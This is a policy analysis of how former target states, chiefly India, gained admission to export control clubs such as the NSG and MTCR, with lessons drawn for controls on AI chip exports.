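# Admitting former target states to export control clubs: India's record and what it means for AI chips

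## What export control clubs are, and how India became their target

An export control club, or supplier club, is an informal group of states that make or sell sensitive goods. Its members agree on which goods should need an export licence and what a government should consider before granting one. Four such clubs exist, none of them based on a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) deals with nuclear goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) with missiles and drones, and the Australia Group with goods that can be used to make chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest and covers conventional arms and a long list of "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

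India's nuclear test of 1974 prompted the creation of the NSG, and for most of the next thirty years members of these clubs refused or delayed exports of reactor fuel, rocket technology and computers to India. India was a target state, meaning one to which a club's members deny or restrict controlled goods. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, but its bid for the NSG failed. Few states have moved from target to member, a change referred to here as graduation. Graduation is newly relevant because the United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and some of the states that import them may hope to graduate too.

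| Club | Founded, and why | What it controls | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975, after India's nuclear test | Nuclear material, reactors, fuel plants; related dual-use goods | 48 | Yes, from the start | Yes, since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran | Chemicals, germs, toxins and the equipment to make them | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
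| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | Above all, rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, with their parts and technology | 35 | Yes, since 1995 | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, to replace the West's Cold War embargo committee | Conventional arms; dual-use goods, including electronics and computers | 42 | Yes, from the start | No |

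### How a club works

Members agree on two documents: guidelines, which set out the conditions and risks to consider, and a control list, which describes the goods in technical detail. Each government then writes these into its own law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies to its own government, which alone decides whether to allow the sale. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) leave the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgment". The Nuclear Suppliers Group likewise does not decide licence applications collectively.

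When a member government refuses an export licence, it sends the other members a denial notice so that the buyer cannot simply go to another supplier. Under the Australia Group's "no undercut" policy, another member may license essentially the same item for the same customer only after consulting the government that refused, though it may then approve the sale. The NSG and the MTCR have similar rules. Wassenaar's rules are looser. Under its founding text, as reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre, a denial notice places no obligation on other members. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes reporting duties that apply only to sales outside the group.

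All four clubs decide by consensus, so any one member can keep an applicant out or a new item off the list. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing in 2026 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, call Russia's blocking of new list items arguably the most serious problem the clubs face. Several major proposals in Wassenaar have failed since 2022. In response, a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls on semiconductors and quantum computers on their own authority after discussing them in Wassenaar, as SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also records.

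Consensus slows admissions too. The MTCR grew from 7 to 35 members, but SIPRI (2022) found that growth had largely stopped in the early 2000s, with the partners apparently in stalemate over newcomers. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined the Australia Group since 2007, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025). The European Leadership Network (2023) makes a practical argument for caution in admitting members to the NSG, since each additional member makes the next consensus harder to reach.

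The Australia Group has a clear admission procedure. A candidate first sends an expression of interest, and the members decide whether to open proceedings. If they do, the candidate files a full application describing its laws, which the members examine before deciding by consensus. It must belong to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons and run a working licensing system with penalties. It must also make, export or transship the controlled goods. Brockmann reads that last condition as a way to leave out states that only receive them. A country that only buys the goods would therefore fail this condition before members considered whether to trust it. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists looser considerations, chiefly a lasting commitment to non-proliferation and effective export controls. The NSG has no formal criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear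 Suppliers Group*.

A state can also follow a club's rules without joining, which is known as adherence. To adhere to the NSG's rules, a state only has to send a letter to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The Australia Group's members do not have to accept a state's adherence, and they do not verify it. An adherent gets briefings, technical help and invitations to some meetings, but takes no part in decisions. Brockmann points out that adherence does not lead automatically to membership, because admission always requires a consensus vote.

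Few states have chosen to adhere to a club's rules without joining. The Australia Group opened its adherence procedure in 2014 and by June 2025 had one adherent, Kazakhstan; Wikipedia's *Australia Group* article adds Albania and Montenegro later that year. The MTCR has four adherents and the NSG six. Brockmann suggests that governments fear accepting what looks like "second class" membership, and notes that Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the Australia Group's lists without declaring adherence. India did take this route, promising in 2005 to follow the NSG and MTCR guidelines while still outside both.

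### Access, a seat and a say

States that seek admission to a club may want three different things from it. Access means getting the goods, which in practice requires a licence from the exporting country's government. A seat means membership, which lets a state help write the lists and guidelines, see confidential denial notices, and veto later applicants. A say means influence over whether another member grants a particular licence.

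Joining an export control club does not guarantee access to other members' technology. MTCR partners have expressly affirmed that membership neither entitles a country to another partner's technology nor obliges any partner to supply it, and their guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members. Membership may make licensing officers more relaxed about an export, but national governments still decide. The NSG differs slightly because its guidelines themselves bar some sales. Since 1992 they have required full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all of a country's nuclear material, before a member supplies nuclear fuel or reactors to any state outside the five that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. Only the members together can waive this requirement for a country, and they did so for India in 2008 without making it a member.

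Members have very little say over one another's exports. A government that has refused a sale can expect another member to consult it before making that sale, and can then argue its case. Members had much more say in COCOM, the committee that Wassenaar replaced. The Western allies used COCOM to control exports to the Soviet bloc, and one member could block another's sale. Its members dissolved it in March 1994 and left licensing decisions to each government.

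### India as a target, 1974 to 2004

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use, with heavy water from the United States. The European Leadership Network traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to this test, though the NSG's own history refers only to a device exploded by "a non-nuclear-weapon State". The group first met in 1975 (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*) and published its guidelines in 1978. Under these, a buyer had to promise not to use the goods for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards, and ask for the supplier's consent before passing anything on.

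One of India's early losses was the American fuel supply for Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay. General Electric had built its two reactors, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply them with enriched uranium. In 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, including those under existing agreements. India, which had not joined the NPT and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors, refused. President Carter pushed through a further shipment in 1980, and France took over the supply in 1982 by arrangement with Washington. The French supply ended after the NSG adopted the full-scope rule in 1992. These controls restricted India's fuel supply but did not cut it off completely. China, then outside the group, sold India fuel in the mid-1990s, and Russia, a member, did so in 2001 over the objections of other members.

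The next dispute concerned rockets. In 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and the technology to build them from the Soviet trading agency Glavkosmos. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations under a law that enforced MTCR standards, though neither Russia nor India belonged to the MTCR. Indian officials could argue that such fuel boils away, so it suits satellite launchers far better than missiles that must be kept ready to fire. But under the MTCR guidelines, members should normally refuse to export complete rocket stages and engines of this class, whatever their purpose. Russia gave way in 1993 and delivered finished engines without the technology to build them. India first reached orbit with its own cryogenic stage in January 2014.

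India tested nuclear weapons again on 11 and 13 May 1998. American law then required President Clinton to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit. In November the Commerce Department added many Indian nuclear, missile, space and defence establishments to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship specified goods without a licence. The rule required licences even for everyday goods that normally needed none. President Bush waived most of the sanctions in September 2001 and shortened the list, and in September 2004 the United States took ISRO's headquarters off it. These were all national measures, so the United States could impose and remove them without a vote in any export control club.

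### The supercomputer dispute

India tried to buy two American supercomputers from Cray Research in the 1980s, and both purchases ran into trouble because a computer that forecasts the monsoon can also simulate a warhead. The first, for weather forecasting, arrived after delays. The second, a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, never left the factory in Wisconsin. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993), a Washington Post article, reported that the Bush administration had argued for two years over how to keep the machine away from weapons work without reaching a decision. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then the design was eleven years old and Cray could find no other buyer.

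Cray's officials thought the safeguards were adequate, and they had some evidence. Indian newspapers had complained of "American highhandedness" when engineers working on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles could not get time on the weather service's Cray. The controls were meant to prevent such uses, but the complaints also show why India resented the terms. It had paid for the machine and could not decide who used it.

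India had meanwhile begun to build its own supercomputers. In 1987 the government decided on a national supercomputer project, and in August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with about $12 million for three years. Most of what is known about the motive comes from *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a chapter by Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Bangalore institute that was to have received the second Cray. He gives delays over the weather-forecasting machine as a major reason, along with a firm belief that India could do the work itself.

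The engineers linked up to 256 small processors, transputers from the British firm Inmos, and divided each problem among them, rather than building a few very fast processors as Cray did. They had a 64-processor prototype ready in about two years and the full machine, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991. Its theoretical peak was one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second, more than 100 times that of any earlier mainframe or minicomputer in India.

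People disagreed immediately about whether denial had sped up India's development of its own supercomputers. Lisa Kjaer of Cray said that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own industry. Auerbach's figures partly supported her. The latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, each one cost $350,000, and the 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. India could also use it in its nuclear programme without permission. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to nuclear exports, argued that the policy was vindicated because India had been forced to make its own machines. In his view, a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

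Patnaik's account weakens the stronger version of Kjaer's claim. In real applications the PARAM 8000 sustained between 100 and 200 megaflops, a tenth to a fifth of its peak, so any comparison based on peak speed overstates its performance. By early 1992 C-DAC had found the basic processor underpowered and moved to an Intel chip. The most advanced Crays remained far ahead. N. Vittal, a former head of the electronics department, warned in Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) of "a big shadow between potential and full realisation".

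C-DAC was already at work before the two-year dispute over the second Cray began, so only earlier delays can have helped prompt PARAM, which Auerbach's report presents as the response of a government tired of licensing battles. Those delays probably brought the money sooner and made the project easier to defend, but there were other causes. Cheap processors had made it possible for many countries to build parallel computers, and Bulgaria was also selling machines at the lower end of the market. None of these accounts compares India with a similar country that could buy freely, so the size of the delays' effect remains a guess. The cryogenic engine is a reason for caution, since denial there also led to a domestic programme, but one that took two decades.

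The weapons establishments that the controls targeted did not have to wait for C-DAC's computers. Patnaik lists parallel computers from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the core of India's nuclear programme, and from a defence research laboratory. Cray later returned to the Indian market. A critic quoted in Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* feared that its return would lead Indian buyers to neglect their own development, and that they would then be refused the newest machines again.

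C-DAC could build PARAM because the United States had withheld the finished computer but the processors PARAM used, first British and then American, stayed on sale. Patnaik writes that C-DAC imported only the chips and developed everything else from scratch. Today's restrictions on AI hardware apply to the processors themselves, so a country denied them could not do what C-DAC did.

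## Former targets admitted before India: Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and China

Several countries moved from target to member before India did. MTCR members worked to stop rocket programmes in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, then admitted all three between 1993 and 1995. Ukraine and South Korea later negotiated entry on easier terms. China, which the United States had sanctioned over missile sales, joined the NSG in 2004 but failed to get into the MTCR the same year. The concessions these six countries made are a baseline for judging India's terms.

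| Country | Joined the NPT | Joined the NSG | Joined the MTCR | Gave up | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1995 | 1994 | 1993 | Condor II missile | Civilian space programme |
| South Africa | 1991 | 1995 | 1995 | Six nuclear weapons; long-range missiles; space launcher | Tactical missiles |
| Brazil | 1998 | 1996 | 1995 | Its SS ballistic missile projects | Space launcher |
| Ukraine | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | Soviet nuclear weapons and the missiles that carried them; a turbine sale to Iran | Scud missiles; space launchers |
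| South Korea | 1975 | 1995 | 2001 | Missiles with ranges above 300 km, until 2012 | Missiles up to 300 km |
| China | 1992 | 2004 | Not admitted | No weapons | Nuclear weapons and missiles |

### Argentina and the Condor II

After Argentina lost the Falklands war to Britain in 1982, its air force began work on a ground-to-ground missile called the Condor II. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993), the missile was meant to carry up to 1,000 pounds about 600 miles. German and Italian companies supplied the project, and Argentina shipped 14 rocket engines to Egypt. The missile never flew, but in 1993 United Nations inspectors in Iraq found two engines from the Argentine factory.

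President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, transferred the Condor missile project to a new civilian space agency in 1991 and closed the factory at Falda del Carmen. The United States also wanted Argentina to give up the hardware. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* lists a shipment of 14 engines and a number of airframes that left for Spain in January 1993, to be destroyed in the United States. Hard-line air force officers held back other parts. The United States declared its support for Argentina's MTCR application that March, but in September the Los Angeles Times still described American sponsorship as conditional on Argentina surrendering all sensitive Condor material.

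The government recovered the missing parts in mid-September, including two guidance systems and three computers, and sent them to Spain. Defence Minister Oscar Camilión declared the dismantling "all finished". American officials were still asking for an X-ray machine, a fuel grinder and a mixer, which Argentina hoped to use for civilian purposes. Argentina joined the MTCR two months later.

Argentina also had to show that it could control its own exports. In April 1992 Menem's government issued a decree on sensitive exports, and a team from the MTCR came to examine the new system that month. The members welcomed the decree but did not admit Argentina at their plenary that summer. Argentina became a member 19 months after the decree.

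Argentina's main reward, a promise of access, came nine months before membership. In February 1993 the United States signed a memorandum that allowed Argentina to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems, and Argentina accepted controls on what it bought or developed.

Menem's critics thought he had conceded too much. Opposition legislators wanted to join the MTCR without destroying the factory's equipment, and in 1997 former president Raúl Alfonsín called the end of the Condor a useless gesture to please the Americans. Argentina later resumed work on rockets. In 1998 it announced plans for a satellite launcher that would conform to MTCR guidelines, and in 2007 it tested a first rocket for the project, which employed some engineers who had worked on the Condor.

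### The American rule of 1993

On 27 September 1993, while Argentina was still disposing of its Condor missile, President Clinton issued a new policy on weapons proliferation. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) set three conditions for American support of a new MTCR member. The country had to subscribe to international non-proliferation standards, enforce effective export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". In practice, the last condition covered missiles that met the MTCR's threshold of carrying a 500 kg payload 300 km.

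The White House text contains no exemption for nuclear powers, but Diamond (1998), in *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession*, reported that the administration exempted the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The exemption was practical, because nobody could have persuaded Russia or China to scrap the missiles that carried their warheads. India had nuclear weapons, but the NPT did not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state, so the rule as written would have required it to give up its missiles. It still had them when it joined the MTCR in 2016.

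*Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR*, an article from about 1997 by Bertsch and Zaborsky of the University of Georgia, gives the reasons for the rule. The regime's membership had nearly quadrupled since 1987. The guidelines were clear about exports to outsiders, but members followed very different practices when they sold to one another. Some governments were trying to join so they could buy larger missiles and better technology, and the administration feared that the regime would become a "missile bazaar".

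The Clinton administration decided to screen applicants rather than try to change the rules on sales between members, which would have required the agreement of more than two dozen governments. Because every admission needs consensus, the United States could impose its own condition by refusing to admit applicants that did not meet it. This condition was American policy, not an MTCR rule, so a later administration could relax it without the other members' agreement, although the applicant would still need their consent to join.

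The same policy gave countries with space programmes a reason to accept these terms. The United States would not support the development or purchase of space launchers by countries outside the MTCR. It would consider exports to members' peaceful launch programmes case by case, though it would not encourage new programmes.

### South Africa and Brazil

South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons, gave up more than any other entrant. President F. W. de Klerk halted the programme after taking office in 1989, and South Africa dismantled the bombs and joined the NPT in 1991 before disclosing them in March 1993. De Klerk's decision came six years before South Africa entered the NSG and the MTCR, so the country probably did not give up the bombs to gain membership, though neither club would probably have admitted it if it had kept them.

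The space launcher was much more clearly a concession. South Africa had developed it alongside a long-range missile and in 1989 tested a modified version of Israel's Jericho. On 30 June 1993, under American pressure, the government agreed not to make long-range missiles and to dismantle its capacity to build large space rockets. Workers filled in the pits used to cast large rocket engines and demolished the equipment used to inspect the engines. The government gave commercial reasons for the decision, but Western diplomats cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Missile Chronology* said that American pressure was decisive.

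According to the same diplomats, the United States feared that the African National Congress, which was about to win power in South Africa, would share missile technology with old friends such as Libya and Cuba. One diplomat thought South Africa was about a year from perfecting a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead more than 1,200 miles.

The United States paid for some of the demolition, including $500,000 for a rocket-motor test site at Rooi Els. In October 1994 the two governments signed an agreement under which South Africa ended its missile programme and promised to follow the MTCR guidelines, but could still temporarily import foreign rockets to launch satellites. South Africa had passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 1993 and issued missile export regulations in 1994. It applied to the MTCR in December 1994 and joined on 13 September 1995. The government's announcement,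 *South Africa Becomes a Member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (SA Communication Service, 1995), mentioned joint ventures with companies in other member states as a likely benefit. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* also described the benefit as access to high-tech and military markets.

Brazil kept its launcher, the VLS, which it had been developing since 1979 from a family of small research rockets. MTCR members had reason to worry about it, because the armed forces ran the space programme in the 1980s and two Brazilian firms used the same technology to develop ballistic missiles. One of them, Avibras, sold artillery rockets to Iraq. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen 1996) describes how the United States persuaded France to block a transfer of rocket-motor technology to Brazil in 1989, much as it later pressed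 Russia over India's cryogenic engines. By the early 1990s the MTCR embargo had almost halted work on the VLS, mainly because Brazil could not get guidance technology.

Brazil began to meet the MTCR's concerns in February 1994, when it put a civilian agency in charge of its space program and promised to follow the regime's guidelines. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso announced that Brazil no longer had, made or intended to make long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction. The Senate passed an export control law on 5 October, and the MTCR admitted Brazil six days later, on condition that it had ended the SS series of ballistic missiles.

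In May 1995 the United States determined that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil. American law called for sanctions, but the United States waived them to encourage Brazil to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. Three years earlier it had sanctioned India's space agency over a Russian rocket deal.

Bowen gives reasons besides the embargo for Brazil's change of policy. Argentina had cancelled the Condor II, which removed one of the main arguments for Brazilian missiles, and Brazil wanted a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The end of military rule had made the change easier. The embargo gave Brazil a strong reason to join, but Brazil already had less use for the missiles.

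Brazil could keep its launcher, while Argentina and South Africa lost theirs. Bertsch and Zaborsky say that the Argentine and South African programmes were at an early stage, so neither government considered them a heavy loss, while Brazil's was more advanced. This explanation fits South Africa poorly if its rocket really was a year from completion. The American fear of a future South African government is a better explanation, and it suggests that the United States judged who would control a rocket as well as the rocket itself.

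Brazil expected membership to bring the technology it lacked. A senior official said it would make German collaboration on the VLS possible, and Bowen thought it would also help Brazil sell launches from its base at Alcântara, near the equator. But the VLS never reached orbit. Flights failed in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 a rocket exploded on the pad and killed 21 people. Membership removed an obstacle to buying parts and expertise, but Brazil still had to find suppliers and make the rocket work.

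Argentina and Brazil also set a precedent for the NSG by joining it before they joined the NPT. Argentina entered the NSG in 1994 and the treaty in 1995, and Brazil entered the NSG in 1996 and the treaty in 1998. France had belonged to the NSG from the start but joined the treaty only in 1992. India could cite these cases, but Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons, and in 1991 they agreed to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. They had in effect taken on the treaty's main obligations before they signed it, whereas India had nuclear weapons and nuclear sites closed to inspectors.

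### Exceptions for Ukraine and South Korea

Ukraine was the first applicant with a strong reason to refuse the American rule. It had inherited one of the world's largest missile industries and a force of 300 km-range Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. It had agreed to give up the nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles on its territory, and in May 1994 it promised to follow the MTCR guidelines, but it would not renounce missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km.

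Ukrainian officials argued that the MTCR was an export control group and had no right to disarm its members. They added that the United States did not apply the condition to everyone, that other members had not endorsed it, and that Ukraine might need the missiles for defence. President Leonid Kuchma had run the country's main missile factory for about a decade, so giving way would also have been hard for him personally.

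The United States offered Ukraine satellite launch business in return. A 1996 agreement allowed Ukraine to sell up to five launches to high orbit through 2001, plus 11 through Sea Launch, a Boeing-led venture that fired Ukrainian rockets from a converted oil rig. Bertsch and Zaborsky expected such incentives to persuade Ukraine to give up its missiles, and thought the United States was unlikely to admit Ukraine before it did so.

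On 6 March 1998 the United States announced that it would support Ukraine's entry without insisting that it give up all its offensive missiles. Ukraine could keep its Scuds until they wore out and did not have to rule out building short-range missiles later. On the same day Ukraine agreed to end its nuclear trade with Iran, which included a $45 million turbine for the Bushehr reactor. Diamond called this a major change in American policy. Kuchma said that the space contracts, each worth $40 million or more, would more than make up for the lost turbine sale. Ukraine joined the MTCR that year.

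The turbine had nothing to do with Ukraine's missiles, so the United States had given up its missile condition in return for help with a different problem. That may not have helped much, since Russia said it would build the turbine itself. This was the first time the United States set aside the 1993 rule for a country that wanted to keep its missiles. By then the United States had a broader interest in Ukraine and was also offering it a nuclear cooperation agreement.

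South Korea's limits came from a separate 1979 agreement, in which it promised the United States not to develop ballistic missiles with ranges above 180 km. This left much of North Korea out of reach. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which reported to Congress in 1998, concluded that South Korea wanted MTCR membership partly to escape this agreement and partly to gain other members' rocket technology.

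After five years of talks, South Korea announced on 17 January 2001 that it would extend its missile range limit to 300 km. The United States backed its immediate entry into the MTCR the same day (Wagner, *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*, 2001). The members admitted it unanimously in Paris on 26 March (Arms Control Association, *South Korea Joins MTCR*, 2001).

South Korea thus entered the MTCR with longer-range missiles than it had previously been allowed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* treats this as a second exception to the American rule. The United States and South Korea made a bigger departure after admission, agreeing in 2012 to let South Korea build missiles that could carry 500 kg for 800 km, far beyond what the 1993 policy would have allowed a new applicant. In 2021 they removed the limits altogether.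 South Korea remained a member throughout. The MTCR guidelines govern exports, so a member that builds a longer-range missile for its own forces does not break the group's rules. The 1993 rule gave the United States much more leverage over applicants than over members.

The rule on giving up missiles became looser as the United States came to want more from applicants than the end of a missile programme. Argentina and South Africa joined after dismantling their projects. Ukraine kept its missiles because the United States wanted its cooperation on Iran, and South Korea got looser terms because it was an ally facing North Korea. Poland and the Czech Republic, which had little else to offer, destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining.

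### China's admission to the NSG and refusal by the MTCR

China was a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so the 1993 rule did not require it to give up missiles, but its exports were a problem. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over China's sale of M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. In October 1994 Washington agreed to lift them in exchange for a promise to follow the MTCR guidelines (Wolfsthal 1994, *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*). China had already given similar assurances in 1991 and 1992. It made a further promise in November 2000, but did not publish the list of missile goods that needed an export licence until August 2002.

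In 2004 China applied to both the NSG and the MTCR. American officials welcomed the NSG application, though the Arms Control Association reported that they remained concerned about Chinese nuclear, chemical and missile dealings. China had made some improvements. It had written its controls into published regulations, and in 2004 it named the home provinces and industries of companies it had punished for export violations. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this was China's first public disclosure of this kind. The NSG admitted China in late May.

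The MTCR took up China's application at its plenary in Seoul in October 2004. The members did not admit China, and their public statement did not mention the application. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* attributed this to China's alleged failure to meet the members' non-proliferation standards. Some members believed Chinese companies were still supplying sensitive technology to countries developing ballistic missiles, including North Korea. At the next plenary, in Madrid in September 2005, the members decided not to consider the application. American and British officials said they still doubted whether China was keeping its promises, according to an Arms Control Association article reposted by China Digital Times.

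Before the Seoul meeting, Zaborsky argued in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that the United States should support China's entry, despite having punished Chinese missile sales for years. He expected opposition from people worried about China's military power, trade practices or human rights record. The case for admission was that a major exporter does more damage outside the rules than inside them. The risk was that China would join, keep selling through companies it did not control well, and then veto any tightening of the control lists. China remains outside the MTCR.

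China therefore got different answers in the same year from two groups with many members in common. One reason is that China had brought its nuclear exports under better control than its missile exports. Another is that the NSG requires full-scope safeguards only for supply agreements made after a country accepts its guidelines. So China could join and keep its earlier reactor contracts with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and does not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites.

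### The Chashma reactors

When China joined the NSG, it had already built one power reactor for Pakistan, at Chashma in the Punjab, and had agreed to build a second. It told the other members about the second reactor, and they accepted it as an existing commitment. By 2010 it was clear that China also intended to supply Chashma 3 and Chashma 4, reactors of about 340 megawatts each. China argued that agreements it had made with Pakistan before joining covered them.

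The United States disagreed, holding that the 2004 understanding covered only what China had declared at the time and that any further reactor needed an exemption granted by the whole group. China did not ask for one. Outsiders could not easily check whether the earlier agreements extended to Chashma 3 and 4, because China and Pakistan had not published them. But if a general promise of cooperation counted as a prior contract, the exception had no clear limit, and a supplier could use it for reactors that nobody had designed when it joined.

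Other members could ask China for the contracts, object at meetings and press their case in private, but they could not stop the sale. The NSG has no court and no penalties. A formal finding that China had broken the guidelines would have needed consensus, and therefore China's assent. Members had also been unable to stop Russia's sale of fuel for Tarapur in 2001.

Individual governments could have retaliated by refusing nuclear exports to China, but that would have been costly because American and French companies were building reactors there. The United States was also poorly placed to insist on full-scope safeguards for Pakistan because it had persuaded the NSG to waive them for India in 2008. Members discussed the Chashma reactors in 2010 but took no collective action.

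Construction of Chashma 3 and 4 began in 2011. The IAEA inspects the two reactors but not Pakistan's whole programme. Chashma 3 started supplying electricity in 2016 and Chashma 4 in 2017. China has since built two much larger reactors near Karachi. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had their best chance to limit this trade in 2004, when China still needed their votes to join. As a member, China could keep supplying Pakistan and block other applicants, as India found when it applied in 2016.

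## What India promised from 2005 to 2008, and the nuclear trade waiver it received

India gained access to nuclear trade almost eight years before it joined any supplier club. Between July 2005 and September 2008 it made promises, first to the United States and then to the NSG, and in return the NSG waived its full-scope safeguards rule for India alone. Unlike Argentina and South Africa, which gave up weapons programmes before they joined the clubs, India kept its programme. It opened some of its reactors to inspectors and tightened its export controls, and it later cited this record to support its membership applications.

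### The joint statement of July 2005

The bargain began when the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, visited Washington in July 2005. In the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), issued on 18 July, Bush said he would ask Congress to change American law and work with allies to adjust international rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel for civilian use. He also said he would encourage other suppliers to quickly consider providing fuel for the Tarapur reactors. Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". This wording let him treat India as a nuclear power in practice without calling it a nuclear-weapon state, a status that the NPT reserves for countries that tested before 1967.

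Singh made eight promises in return.

| Promise in July 2005 | What India did |
|---|---|
| Separate civilian from military nuclear sites and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA | Named 14 power reactors as civilian in 2006; still keeps eight working reactors out |
| Put the civilian sites under IAEA safeguards | Concluded an agreement in 2008 and began adding reactors in 2009 |
| Sign and follow an Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's powers | Signed a narrow version in 2009, in force since 2014 |
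| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | Has not tested since May 1998 |
| Work towards a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons | Supported negotiations; no treaty exists, and India did not stop production |
| Not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can yield bomb material, to states without it | Called this its existing policy and repeated the pledge in 2008 |
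| Secure sensitive goods through export control law | Passed the law in May 2005, before the summit |
| Align with and adhere to the NSG and MTCR guidelines | Aligned its controls by 2006; sent the NSG adherence letter in the required form only in 2016 |

Most of these promises committed India to things it was already doing. The Indian government counted the last five as already fulfilled, at least as far as aligning its controls with the guidelines, in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). The new commitments were the separation of the reactors, the declaration, the inspections and the Additional Protocol.

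India passed its Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems Act two months before the summit, and Bush welcomed it in the joint statement. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, wrote that India's controls now covered re-exports as well as exports. They also included "catch-all" powers, which let a government block the sale of an unlisted item because of who is buying it or why. India needed such a law even without the nuclear deal, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had required every state to adopt one since 2004.

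### Which reactors India opened to inspectors

Separating India's civilian reactors from its military ones was awkward because the weapons programme had grown out of the power programme and still shared sites with it. The government reserved the right to decide which sites were civilian. It would class a site as civilian only if inspections there would not harm national security, and it would exclude a site inside a larger military complex even if its work was civilian.

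Singh gave parliament the final list on 11 May 2006. The Government of India's *India’s final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006) classed as civilian 14 of the 22 power reactors then working or under construction. The IAEA already inspected four of them, two at Tarapur and two in Rajasthan. Another two were the large reactors India was building with Russian help at Kudankulam, in the far south. The other eight were Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, which India would open to inspection between 2007 and 2014. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted these eight as the reactors the plan added to international inspection. The government preferred to measure the change by capacity, with the inspected share rising from 19 to 65 per cent.

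India kept the other eight power reactors closed to inspectors, along with its breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, which can make more plutonium than they use. It agreed that in 2010 it would shut down CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 test, which meant inspectors would never enter it. India also promised to accept safeguards on all future civilian reactors, but kept the sole right to decide which ones were civilian.

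India negotiated what the IAEA (2008) described as an "umbrella agreement" instead of full-scope safeguards. Under it, a site becomes subject to inspection once India notifies the agency of it. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August 2008. Rediff, an Indian news site, reported in October 2009 that India had placed the first two reactors, both in Rajasthan, under the agreement.

India accepted these inspections "in perpetuity" in exchange for fuel guarantees. The United States would support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to last the reactors' lifetime and, if supplies still stopped, would call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. India also reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running, which might include withdrawing them from inspection after a fuel cut-off. Kimball (2008), writing for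 the Arms Control Association on the day of the NSG's decision, argued that India could not legally do so. He added that the Indian government had suggested the opposite to its parliament.

India signed its Additional Protocol in May 2009 and brought it into force in July 2014. These protocols normally help the IAEA search for undeclared nuclear work, but India's mainly requires it to report its nuclear exports. The Arms Control Association had already noted in *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* that any Indian protocol would be largely symbolic while India ran a weapons sector that inspectors could not enter.

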